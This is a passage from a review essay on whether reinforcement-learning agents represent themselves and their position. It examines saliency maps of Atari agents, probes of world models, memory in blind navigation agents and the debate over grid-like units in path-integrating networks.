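Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the policy depended almost entirely on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. After the agent played the winning shot, the map centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the ball and opponent move so predictably that the agent needs little information about them from any one frame. They conclude that the agent had overfitted to this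 opponent.

The agents for Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game, were weaker, and their maps looked quite different. Several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors and did not track the Pac-Man icon, the character they controlled. Pac-Man eats the dots along its route, so visited corridors look different from the rest and roughly indicate where it is. If this reading is right, these agents used information about their own location without singling out the object they moved.

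The policy (the actor) and the value estimate (the critic) often depended on different parts of the screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. As training progressed, the policy came to depend on the ball and paddle, and the value estimate on the upper left corner, where the agent would dig a tunnel through the wall. In Space Invaders, the policy became sensitive to an alien as the agent took aim at it, and the value estimate did so later, shortly before the reward for hitting it. Both were also sensitive to the area above the agent's ship, which shows whether the ship has cover or a clear shot.

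In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent whose design lets researchers observe this. At each step, the agent's recurrent state produces four queries, which are lists of numbers that specify what to look for. The network compares each query with every location on the screen and assigns each location an attention weight. The weights for a query again add up to 1. The network then takes a weighted sum of the information at all locations and passes only this sum to the part that chooses the action, so almost no information gets through from a location with almost no weight.

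In most games, attention was high on the player's character, as well as on enemies, useful items and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, attention spread from the character along the paths it might take. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention followed the ship, one on each side, and when a bullet crossed one of them, the agent moved the other way. The agent checks for danger around the ship, which is closer to singling out an object than merely encoding its coordinates.

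Mott and colleagues also made saliency maps for this agent and a more conventional one playing Ms. Pac-Man. Both policies depended mainly on the area around Pac-Man. The value estimates, which predict how well the agent will do, drew on information farther from the character. The conventional agent's estimate depended mostly on the displayed score, while the attention agent's depended on paths further ahead.

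### Are these maps explanations?

A saliency map measures how much the output changes, but the accounts above also include reasons for the change. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2019) objects to this step. It collects claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of Atari agents, including those about the Pong agent's paddle and the Space Invaders agent's aiming. It treats such maps as a way to explore an agent's behaviour, not as explanations of it. An explanation implies further predictions, which researchers have to test by changing the game.

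When Greydanus and colleagues tested their Pong agent, they blurred only the current frame, but the agent's recurrent state could still hold the ball's position and speed from earlier frames. If the agent responds little to blurring the ball, it might not use the ball at all, or it might already have enough information to predict the ball's path. To tell these apart, a researcher could change the ball's path in mid-flight and see whether the paddle still moves to where the ball was originally heading. Delfosse and colleagues have described Pong agents that follow the enemy's paddle instead of the ball. Such an agent could play well as long as the enemy's movements predicted the ball's.

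How the image is altered also matters. In most Atari games, a black patch effectively deletes an object because the background is close to black, while a patch of random colours adds something new. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) uses both when comparing saliency methods, so that the comparison depends less on either one.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency method by training agents on frames with a few extra pixels that revealed an expert player's likely move. The saliency maps highlighted these pixels in all three games, although the agents' play looked the same as that of agents without useful hints. This confirms that the method can find a region the agent depends on, but not that researchers will interpret an unfamiliar map correctly.

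Mott and colleagues pasted an extra enemy fish into the image in the submarine game Seaquest. It came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent turned its attention to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. In another test, the team removed all attention weights below a tenth of the largest one, and scores in four games held up, so the agent relied mainly on the regions with high attention.

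The fish experiment tests the agent's response to an enemy. A matching test for the agent's own character would add a second, identical submarine that ignored the controls. An agent that identified its submarine by appearance alone couldn't tell which one it controlled, but an agent that tracked the effects of its actions could after a few moves. Mott and colleagues' agent receives its previous action as an input, so it has the information it would need to do this. Neither they nor Greydanus and colleagues ran such a test, and their maps can't distinguish between the two kinds of agent.

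### The paddle in learned simulators of Breakout and Pong

More recent work has moved from agents to world models, networks that learn to predict what a game will show next. A policy can train on these predictions instead of the real game. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. Because neither model is a policy, the results concern how a network represents the game, not how an agent chooses its moves.

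IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Zhang recorded each model's activations on 10,000 frames per game and fitted linear probes to them, using position labels from the console's memory as Anand and colleagues had done. The table gives the best R² for Breakout.

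| Input to the probe | Paddle position | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.999 | −1.31 | −0.48 |
| IRIS | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DIAMOND | 1.000 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A negative R² means that a probe predicts worse than always guessing the average. The models' near-perfect scores for the paddle are less informative than their lower scores for the ball, because a linear probe can read the paddle's position directly from the pixels. The paddle moves along a fixed line at the bottom of the screen. A linear probe can't read the ball's position from the pixels, so the models' processing must have made it linearly readable.

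Zhang also intervened on IRIS in Breakout. For each probe, the experiment shifted the activations in the model's layer 5 along the direction that the probe had found:

h′ = h + αŵ

where h is the original list of activations, ŵ is the probe's direction and α is the size of the shift. Larger shifts produced larger changes in the model's predictions, with a correlation of 0.97 for the paddle and for both ball coordinates. At α = 40, the paddle shift changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball shifts did. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions and perhaps relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's.

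The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than the correlations suggest. Pushing activations further in almost any direction might change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with a random direction. Zhang measures the change with KL divergence, which shows how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ but not in what way. It would be more convincing if a shift towards "paddle further right" made the model predict a frame with the paddle further right.

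These experiments also leave open whether the simulators encode the paddle as the object the player controls. The definition from Bellemare and colleagues suggests a direct test, since both models take the player's actions as input. A researcher could give a model the same history with two different actions and compare the predicted frames. If the frames differed only in the paddle's position, the model would have learned which object responds to the controls, and the researcher could then use probes to look for where it stores that information.

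## Do navigation agents keep track of their own position?

Every frame of Breakout shows the whole playing field, so a network can read the paddle's position from the screen. An agent inside a building may see only a few metres of corridor, and the corridor on the next floor may look exactly the same. When several positions match the current observation, the agent can only tell them apart by using information from earlier in the episode.

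One way to do so is path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's own movements. When an agent with heading θ moves a distance d, its coordinates change to

x′ = x + d cos θ and y′ = y + d sin θ

Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0), facing along the x-axis, and moves 0.25 metres per step. Four steps take it to (1, 0). If it then turns left by 90 degrees and takes two more steps, it reaches (1, 0.5). Each new position is calculated from the previous one, so the network has to keep a running total in its recurrent state. Collisions make this harder. If the agent pushes against a wall for four steps and counts them as movement, its position estimate will be off by a metre from then on.

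### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate virtual copies of real houses. The agents had no sight, hearing or touch, and sensed only egomotion, the change in their own position and heading between steps. Each agent received the coordinates of a target relative to its starting position. At each step it could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 metres of the target. The network was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with no component designed for maps. Training rewarded the agents for getting closer to the target and for stopping there.

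This sensor adds up the "blind" agent's movements without error and gives the network the agent's current position and heading relative to the start. Finding that position in the recurrent state with a probe would therefore reveal little, much like probing for "my rook" in AlphaZero. It is more informative to ask what the network works out from the position, such as where the walls are.

The blind agents reached the target in 95.1 per cent of episodes in houses new to them, compared with 94.0 per cent for an agent with a depth camera and a larger training dataset. But the blind agents took longer routes. The standard measure of efficiency scores a successful run as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed run as 0. The blind agents averaged 62.9 per cent on this measure and the sighted agent 83.0 per cent. A simple program that heads for the target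 and follows any wall in the way scored only 46 per cent, even with an oracle choosing whether it went left or right.

The blind agents spent most of each episode close to a wall. Agents trained in a single house, with coordinates fixed to that house, did not. They learned almost the shortest paths but failed every test in a new house, because their weights had stored the layout of the old one. Agents that train in hundreds of houses, with a new coordinate system in every episode, can't rely on their weights like this, so anything specific they encode about the current house has to be in the recurrent state.

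The agents have no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when they try to move forward and their position changes less than usual. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from the recurrent state whether the last action had caused a collision, and it was right 98 per cent of the time. They compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, although always answering "no" would beat 50 per cent if most steps are free of collisions. A probe restricted to 10 of the 3,072 activations still reached 96 per cent. When plotted, these ten activations fell into four clusters, one for collisions, one for successful forward moves and two for turns.

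These collision neurons encode a fact about the agent that no single input contains, because it depends on both the attempted action and its effect. Comparing actions with their effects would also let an Atari agent discover which paddle it controls. But Wijmans and colleagues do not report switching off the ten neurons, so it is unclear whether the agents use them to follow walls.

### Does the agent use its memory?

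The team tested how far back the agents' memory goes by rebuilding the recurrent state from only the most recent k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the target. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average. This figure is approximate because the agents had never trained with a shortened memory and might have performed better if they had. Agents trained with a fixed memory limit did perform better at that limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, they did not match an agent with unrestricted memory.

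In a second experiment, after the first agent had reached the target, the team placed another agent at the original starting point and gave it the first agent's memory, in the form of its final recurrent state. The second agent had the same design and sensors, but the team had trained it separately to start with a memory of this kind. Its paths scored 85.0 per cent for efficiency, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent's.

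That comparison overstates the memory's benefit, because the second agent attempted only the episodes that the first had completed. As controls, the team gave some second agents an empty memory and others the memory of an untrained network led along the same route. Compared with both controls, the trained agent's memory improved efficiency by 13 points and success by 4 points. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, so the benefit depends on what the network learned to store.

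The second agent did not simply replay the first agent's moves. It did equally well when it had to return from the target to the start. It also skipped many of the first agent's excursions (stretches of path that loop back on themselves) and crossed some floor that the first agent had never visited. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first path, little more than one forward step. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from skipping excursions.

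The memory limit experiment shows that the original agent depends on its recurrent state, and the transplant experiment shows that this state contains information about the house that another network can learn to use. Neither experiment changes only the stored position or only the stored map, so they do not show which parts of the memory guide the agent's choices.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder, a larger network than a linear probe, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final recurrent state. The plan covered the open floor within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by intersection over union, which is the area two maps share divided by the total area they cover together. The average score was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. Some of the detail came from patterns the decoder had learned about houses. For example, when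 an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor.

Another decoder estimated the agent's earlier positions relative to its present one. For positions 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder that received the recurrent state from a different run. The method also worked for positions about ten steps ahead, but not for the distant future. Errors were larger for positions on excursions, so the agent's record of its own path tends to omit the parts that did not help it reach the target.

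Another test comes closest to showing that the network itself does path integration. The team set the position and heading inputs to zero, so a second agent could use only the transplanted memory and its own previous action. It often completed trips of up to five metres. In general, this requires an agent to update its position from its own actions and allow for collisions it can't sense, but short trips may require much less. The return trip was easier than the outward one because the agent started out facing away from its destination, so it could make progress by turning round and walking forward. The team also had to add a reward for facing the right way, because the agent otherwise had trouble learning to turn round.

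The results for agents with depth cameras were mixed. Floor plans decoded from a trained sighted agent scored 40.1 per cent, higher than the blind agents' 32.5 but lower than the 42.9 from an untrained network. On a measure that gives equal weight to open floor and obstacles, the trained agent scored 61.8 and the untrained network 53.1. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent that can see its surroundings may find simpler solutions than a detailed map. Their evidence for maps in memory therefore applies mainly to agents that had little other information to use.

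### When position is not an input

In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks on a memory dependent maze navigation task*, Jude and Hennig (2020) gave their agent no information about its location or movement. As it moved around a T-shaped maze, it received the colours of the walls in four directions and a tone indicating which arm would hold the reward. They first trained the network to predict the next wall colours, then to find the reward while still predicting colours.

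Individual units became active in particular parts of the maze, like place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory. Together these units covered the whole maze, and a single-layer classifier could decode the agent's location from them. This is a fairly easy case, because the maze never changed and a network could recognise many places by their distinctive wall colours. But the activity did not depend only on what the agent saw. When Jude and Hennig stopped the agent at the junction, the decoded location continued down one of the arms. A network can evidently activate its code for a place when the agent is somewhere else, so the decoded location may not be the agent's current one. The decoded location did not move ahead in this way when they trained the network on the reward alone, without colour prediction.

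The training objective matters even more in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, where Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents in ForageWorld, a survival game. The world is a 96 × 96 grid, and the agent sees only the 9 × 11 block around it. It has to find cows and lakes, avoid predators and sleep when it is tired. Each episode has a new layout. Cows become scarce where the agent has eaten, so it has to leave feeding areas and return later. The agent's network has 512 recurrent units.

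Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict how far the agent had moved since an earlier step or would move by a later one. They used the first 75 per cent of each episode for training and the rest for testing. In allocentric coordinates, which are relative to a fixed point in the world (here the starting square), the decoders beat a baseline guess based on average movement for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They did no better than chance in egocentric coordinates, which are relative to the agent's own body, as in "three squares ahead and two to the left".

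However, the team had trained the agents in their baseline set-up to report their position. Besides choosing actions and estimating value, the network produced an estimate of its coordinates relative to the start, and training minimised

usual training loss + 0.025 × ‖p̂ − p‖²

where p is the true position and p̂ is the network's estimate. The estimate came from the same recurrent state that the decoders used. Since the training program had supplied the correct coordinates throughout training, it is not very surprising that a decoder could find them afterwards.

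When the team trained agents without this extra loss, decoding fell to chance. The decodable position therefore did not arise from the reward alone, although the paper's abstract describes planning-like behaviour that arises "purely through emergent dynamics". The loss may also explain why only the allocentric position was decodable, since the network had to report its position in that form. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead connect this result with the agents' habit of returning to their starting point.

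Agents without the extra loss moved around much like the others. Much of their exploration therefore did not require a position that a linear decoder could read. But they collected less reward in large arenas, though not in small ones, which the team attributes to their inability to encode position. If that is right, position was useful to these agents, yet training on reward did not produce a readable code for it. Alternatively, the extra loss may have helped the network learn in some other way. Shifting the encoded position could help decide between these explanations, but the team did not alter any activations.

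Simmons-Edler and colleagues also report that agents were slightly more likely to return to areas where their position estimates had been less accurate. They call this error "uncertainty", but they calculated it by comparing the estimates with the true position, which the agents never received. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents encode how unsure they are of their location. Some other factor, such as an area's distance from the start, could cause both the large errors and the return visits. How recently the agent had visited an area and how many cows it had seen there also had much larger effects on whether it returned.

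### Does a decodable position amount to a self-model?

The NetHack agents of Immertreu and colleagues were not given their coordinates or trained to report them. The researchers first used non-recurrent networks that took the whole map as input, then recurrent networks that took only a small square of the map around the agent. They trained one kind of agent in an empty room, and others in a room with monsters, a room with hidden traps that teleport the agent to a random square, or an unlit room with both.

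With the five-by-five view, probes on the recurrent state predicted the correct coordinate between 25.1 and 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent by chance. The researchers excluded the two outermost rows and columns on each side, so no wall was visible from any test position. The table gives the percentages for the most accurate type of probe, a small non-linear network applied to the LSTM's cell state, which is designed for longer storage.

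| Room | 5 × 5 view | 3 × 3 view |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 37.4 | 59.7 |
| Monsters | 67.4 | 54.7 |
| Teleportation traps | 47.3 | 36.3 |
| Monsters and traps, unlit | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Chance | 9.1 | 7.7 |

These scores are for one coordinate at a time, so the probes would identify the exact square less often. The pattern across rooms is also hard to interpret. Teleportation should disrupt any running total of the agent's movements, and accuracy was lower with traps than in the empty room when the view was 3 × 3, but it was higher with the larger view. Immertreu and colleagues repeated each measurement ten times, retraining the probe but not the agent, so some of the differences between rooms may be differences between individual agents.

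The comparison with chance is weaker than it looks, because the 9.1 per cent figure is correct only if the agent is equally likely to be in any of 11 columns. If agents spend more time near the middle, on their way between random starting points and goals, a probe could beat 9.1 per cent by always predicting a central column. Immertreu and colleagues also report no control with an untrained network, which would be needed to show how much of the accuracy comes from training. Even random recurrent weights can preserve a trace of recent observations, such as a wall that was in view two steps earlier, that would help a probe estimate the agent's position.

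Low scores are also hard to interpret. In the experiment where the network received the whole map, its input showed exactly where the agent was, but probes in the room with traps still scored below 9 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent by chance. The low scores may therefore reflect how the researchers trained their probes as much as what the network encodes.

Even if better controls confirmed the result, the claim that it reveals a rudimentary self-model as well as a world model would still need a separate argument. Immertreu and colleagues base the claim on a theory by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in which a basic form of consciousness requires a model of the self, a model of the world and a representation of how they interact. By their definitions, a world model processes perceptions of the outside, and a self-model processes perceptions of the agent's internal state. A position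 inferred from views of a room therefore belongs to the world model. The researchers had even removed the part of the network that reads NetHack's status line, which displays facts such as the character's health.

The paper replies, in effect, that the LSTM's memory is itself a record of the agent's internal states. But every recurrent network has such a memory, including one that predicts the weather, so by this standard self-models would be far too common. The paper states that its findings are not evidence of consciousness and leaves separating the two kinds of model to future work.

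One way to start would be to probe for the positions of other things. Immertreu and colleagues probed only for the agent's own coordinates, so their results can't show whether the network encodes these any differently from a monster's. They propose two other experiments, one of which is a causal intervention on the encoded position. For example, if the staircase is in column 7 and the agent is in column 3, changing the agent's encoded position to column 12 should make it walk the wrong way. That result would show that the agent uses the encoded position to navigate, though it could do so without a self-model.

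The other proposal is to give the agent internal variables, such as its health, and base its reward on them. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) built something similar by hand. They added a fixed statistical model that infers a "pain" state from the agent's recent well-being and feeds it into the reward, so the agent did not have to learn a model of its own condition.

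ForageWorld agents come closer to the proposal, because their reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half. But the network receives all four values as inputs at every step, so finding them in its activations would not show that it had inferred anything about its body. The game also has hidden timers, not among the listed inputs, that determine when the agent will next lose a point of food, water or energy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded these timers but report no attempt to decode them from the network. If a probe could recover a timer much better from a trained network than from an untrained one, that would be evidence that the agent keeps track of its own condition between the changes it can observe.

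## Do grid-like codes show that an agent learned to locate itself?

The ForageWorld agents had a readable position code only when the training program gave them the correct coordinates to learn from. The same caution applies to a much-discussed claim that an artificial agent developed a mammal's code for position. In 2018, researchers from DeepMind and University College London reported that units in a navigation network became active at regularly spaced places, much like the grid cells in a rat's brain. Later experiments found that most networks trained to track their position do so without developing this pattern, which weakens the case for treating it as a sign that a network locates itself.

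### How repeating patterns give one position

A grid cell is active at many points in a room, which form a triangular lattice across the floor, whereas a place cell is active in only one or a few parts of the room. Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region near the hippocampus. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in one module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to each other so that together they cover the floor. Other modules in the same animal have different spacings.

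One active grid cell is consistent with many locations, but several modules together can narrow these down to one. In a corridor with positions marked every metre from 0 to 34, one module might have five cells and repeat every 5 metres, and another might have seven cells and repeat every 7 metres. The active cell in each module gives the remainder when the position is divided by that module's spacing. At 17 metres, the remainders are 2 and 3. The first remainder fits positions 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 and 32, and the second fits 3, 10, 17, 24 and 31. Only 17 is on both lists. Twelve cells can therefore distinguish 35 positions, which would take 35 cells if each position had its own.

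This code also makes path integration easy. If the animal walks 4 metres forward, the first remainder changes from 2 to 6, which wraps round to 1, and the second changes from 3 to 7, which wraps round to 0. Only position 21 has remainders 1 and 0. Each module can make this update without information from the other. Cells with irregularly scattered active spots could encode as many positions, but the network would have to learn separately what follows each combination of active cells.

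Subtracting two codes gives the distance between two places. If the animal is at 17 and remembers a goal at 31, the goal's remainders are 1 and 3. The first differs from the animal's by −1, which wraps round to 4, and the second differs by 0. The only distance below 35 with remainders 4 and 0 is 14. Neuroscientists call this vector-based navigation, and it would let an animal head straight for a goal across ground it had never visited.

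There is good evidence that grid cells help animals track their position. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which removing one type of receptor from mice disrupted their grid cells but not other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration.

### A network that learned from the correct position

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) first trained a network that chose no actions. It received the velocity of a simulated rodent moving around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. An LSTM processed this input and passed its output to a layer of 512 units, which drove two sets of output units. One set stood for place cells and the other for head-direction cells, which are active when an animal faces a particular way. The training was supervised, meaning that the network learned from right answers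 instead of rewards. At every time step, the training program supplied the correct activity for all the output units.

After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained one. The team then mapped where in the arena each of the 512 units was active and gave each map a grid score, which measures how hexagonal the pattern is. The maps of 129 units (25.2 per cent) scored significantly higher than shuffled versions of the same maps. Their grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, and the ratio between successive spacings, about 1.5, is within the range reported for rodents. Other units resembled head-direction cells (10.2 per cent) or cells that are active near walls (8.7 per cent).

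The result was repeatable. Over 100 retrainings, an average of 23 per cent of units were grid-like. However, no grid-like units appeared without regularisation, meaning techniques that stop a network from relying too heavily on particular weights or units. The need to track position was therefore not enough to produce the pattern. The main regularisation technique was dropout, which switched off a random half of the layer's units at each time step. Banino and colleagues compare dropout to noise in the brain.

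The team built a network of this kind into a reinforcement-learning agent only afterwards. The grid network still learned by supervision, but its velocity signals were now noisy, and 5 per cent of the time it also received an estimate of place and heading based on the agent's camera images. A second LSTM, trained on reward, chose the actions. Its inputs included the grid network's current activations and, once the agent had found the goal, a "goal grid code", which was a stored copy of the activations from when the agent reached it. The agent therefore learned from reward to use a position code that supervised learning had already produced.

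Banino and colleagues report that, in a maze whose doors opened and closed at random, the agent with the grid-like code scored 284.3 on average, compared with 90.5 for an agent that received place-cell activity instead and 48.7 for one that received neither. A professional human player scored 240.5 after ten practice episodes. These results don't isolate the contribution of the grid-like units. In the simpler arena where the team counted them, they made up only 21.4 per cent of the layer that supplied the code.

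### Did the agent use the grid-like units?

Banino and colleagues tested whether the agent used the grid code by changing it. After the agent had found the goal, they replaced its goal grid code with the activations for a random location elsewhere in the arena. The agent went straight to that location and circled it, although no goal was there. The intervention produced the specific behaviour predicted, which is strong evidence that the agent used the code. An agent trained without any goal code did no better than the baseline agent with no grid network.

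To test the grid-like units specifically, the team silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code and measured the average score over 100 episodes.

| Silenced quarter of the goal code | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most grid-like units | 126.1 |
| Random units | 152.5 |
| Non-grid units with patchy activity | 151.7 |

Silencing the most grid-like units reduced the score modestly, by about 17 per cent compared with silencing random units. The main text of the accepted manuscript calls the random units non-grid units, but this hardly matters because silencing non-grid units in a separate test gave almost the same score as silencing random ones. Banino and colleagues suggest that the reduction would have been larger if they had not trained these agents with incomplete goal codes, which gave the agents a chance to adapt to missing units.

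Both interventions changed the agent's record of the goal's location but left its code for its own current position unchanged. The agent's direct path to the false goal suggests that it compared the goal code with some estimate of its own location, and the current grid code is the obvious candidate for that estimate. A more direct test would replace the current grid code with the code for another location. If the agent relies on the current grid code, it should then set off in the direction that would lead to the goal from that other location.

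### Which training choices produce grids?

*Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported lattices in a much simpler network the same year. The network had 100 recurrent units and was trained to output its x and y coordinates from its speed and direction, with penalties for high activity and large input and output weights. Some units developed regular lattices, which tended to be rectangular in square arenas and were more triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas. A rat's grid cells typically form triangular lattices even in a square box. Cueva and Wei point out that laboratory rats have usually experienced spaces of other shapes, and they suggest testing rats raised in a single square environment.

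Hexagonal lattices appeared more clearly in networks whose targets had a particular form. In work first presented in 2019 and later published as *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict the activity of simulated place cells. Each simulated cell's activity was the difference between a narrow bump and a wide one:

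activity at distance d = a × exp(−d²/2s²) − b × exp(−d²/2S²)

Here d is the distance from the cell's preferred place, s and S are the widths of the narrow and wide bumps, and a and b are their heights. With invented values of a = 1, b = 0.5, s = 10 centimetres and S = 20 centimetres, the activity is 0.5 at the preferred place, −0.17 at 20 centimetres from it and almost zero at 60 centimetres. The cell is active at its preferred place and suppressed in a ring around it.

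This ring favours a particular spacing. Any smooth pattern across a floor is a sum of waves of different lengths. In a set of simple bumps, the longest waves are the strongest, so no spacing stands out. Subtracting the wide bump weakens the long waves and leaves an intermediate length as the strongest. A network can reproduce such targets efficiently with units that repeat at that length. If activity can't fall below zero, the theory predicts that these units form hexagonal lattices instead of square ones.

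Sorscher and colleagues also argued that the hexagonal units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than low-pass-filtered noise, which is random values across a floor that have been smoothed. Smoothing leaves irregular blobs, some of which are spaced roughly like a grid by chance. Smoothed noise is a more demanding comparison than a shuffled version of a unit's own map.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often training networks on path integration produces grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, training algorithm, target and many other settings. They searched mainly around settings that had already produced grids, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passed the threshold. Most of the networks learned to track position with an error below 10 centimetres,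 but few had any grid-like units.

Whether grids appeared depended on the training target. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or simple bumps did not develop them. Grids appeared when the target was a difference of softmaxes. This target is similar to the formula above, except that the program rescales each of the two bumps across all the simulated cells before subtracting. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers had described the plain difference of bumps, but those papers' code used the rescaled version. With the plain version, they found only one run in 1,086 that did at least as well as the rescaled target, and two repeats of that run with different random starts failed.

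The target also set the gra grid's spacing, with wider bumps producing wider grids. Almost every network had a single spacing, whereas a rat has several modules with different spacings. When the researchers made the simulated place cells more like recorded ones, by varying their widths and making each cell active in several places, the networks still tracked their position accurately but developed no grids.

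### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results agreed with their theory. They argued that hexagonal grids appear reliably in the cases the theory predicts, and only in those. They also released code in which simple bumps did produce lattices, and reported that grids still appeared when they changed the width of the target.

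Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory explains the effect of the targets and has little to do with path integration. Its central problem is to choose unit maps g that minimise

‖P − ggᵀP‖² + a penalty that constrains g

where P contains the targets' activity at every location. Nothing in this expression refers to movement. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves shown that grids can develop in shallow networks that merely reproduce the targets and receive no velocity signal.

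The new code for simple bumps used a different architecture, similar to Banino's, with 50 per cent dropout. It produced square lattices, which disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate or training algorithm, although the networks still tracked their position equally well. The reply covered target widths of only 11 to 13 centimetres, while the original study had covered 8 to 20. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their wider test with networks as large as those in the reply and again found that grids depended heavily on the target width.

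Both groups agree that the targets help determine whether grids appear. They disagree about whether the targets are reasonable models of place cells, and whether it is fair to say that grids emerge from training on path integration. The critics have the better case on the first question, because place-cell recordings fit simple bumps better than bumps with a suppressed ring. Dorrell and Whittington agree that this is a serious problem for the theory, but they don't think the need for precise settings rules it out, because the brain could use those settings.

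The most informative result about self-location is that thousands of networks without grid cells still output their position to within 10 centimetres. A researcher who searched these networks for grid cells might have concluded that they did not encode their position.

Grids can also appear in networks that don't track a position. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour in networks without recurrence that they trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as evidence that grid coding is an effective representation in general. If so, a grid-like unit could encode something other than the agent's location.

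### What path integration adds

Path integration does affect the pattern. Dorrell and Whittington reviewed models that encode position well without having to update it from movement. Some of these produce hexagonal lattices, but the lattices point in different directions, often 30 degrees apart. When the same models also have to path-integrate, the lattices line up as they do in a rat's module. Alignment across many units is therefore better evidence of path integration than a single unit's hexagonal map.

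The review also compares the best codes under different requirements. In these calculations, a network must give different positions different codes while keeping its activity non-negative and limited. If path integration is required, the code also has to satisfy

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x

where g(x) is the code for position x, and W(Δx) is a set of weights that depends only on the movement Δx. One rule for "a step north" then has to work everywhere, as it did for the remainders in the corridor.

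The result also depends on how the calculation scores the separation between codes. A linear score rewards the network for moving two codes further apart even when they are already easy to distinguish. A non-linear score instead penalises each pair of positions by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between their codes and σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, increasing D from 1 to 2 reduces the penalty from 0.61 to 0.14, but increasing it from 4 to 5 changes almost nothing. The network therefore gains most by separating positions whose codes are still close together. With few units available, the best codes are as follows.

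| Score | No path integration | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Non-linear | Cells with several scattered active places | Several grid modules |

With enough units, place cells are best in all four cases, so grids are a good way to track position with limited resources. They offer less advantage in an artificial network with units to spare, and training may produce some other adequate code anyway.

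### Tracking position without the grid units

A network's grid units may not be the ones that track the agent's position. In *iScience*, Schøyen and colleagues (2023) attributed path integration in virtual agents to "toroidal cells" rather than grid cells. A torus is the surface of a doughnut. It describes a position code that returns to its starting value when the agent moves far enough in either of two directions.

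In Dorrell and Whittington's summary, the networks contained band-like units, which are active in parallel stripes across the floor. These units appeared to do the path integration, and the networks could track their position without the grid units. Later work by Chu and colleagues offers an explanation, in which the network splits movement across the floor into two directions and keeps a separate repeating count for each, like the remainders in the corridor. Together, the two circular counts form a torus. The training target then encourages the network to build grid units from the band-like ones.

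The brain seems to update its position differently from trained networks, and the difference is still unexplained. In the leading model of the brain, some cells respond to both a grid position and a direction of movement, and they pass activity on to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that measured connections between neurons match this arrangement. They conclude that grid cells are an efficient code for path integration, and that networks trained to track and encode position under suitable biological constraints robustly develop them. But they say that the exact constraints remain unclear, and that no model trained on a task yet reproduces all the main features of the biological system.

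Banino's network also separates its grid-like units from the part that tracks the agent's position. The units are in a layer that receives the LSTM's output and has no recurrent connections, so the running total of the agent's movements must be in the LSTM. Silencing the grid-like units could show whether the policy needs them to reach a goal, but testing how the agent tracks its position would require altering the LSTM's recurrent state.

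## What do agents in StarCraft, Dota 2 and Quake encode about their own units and chances?

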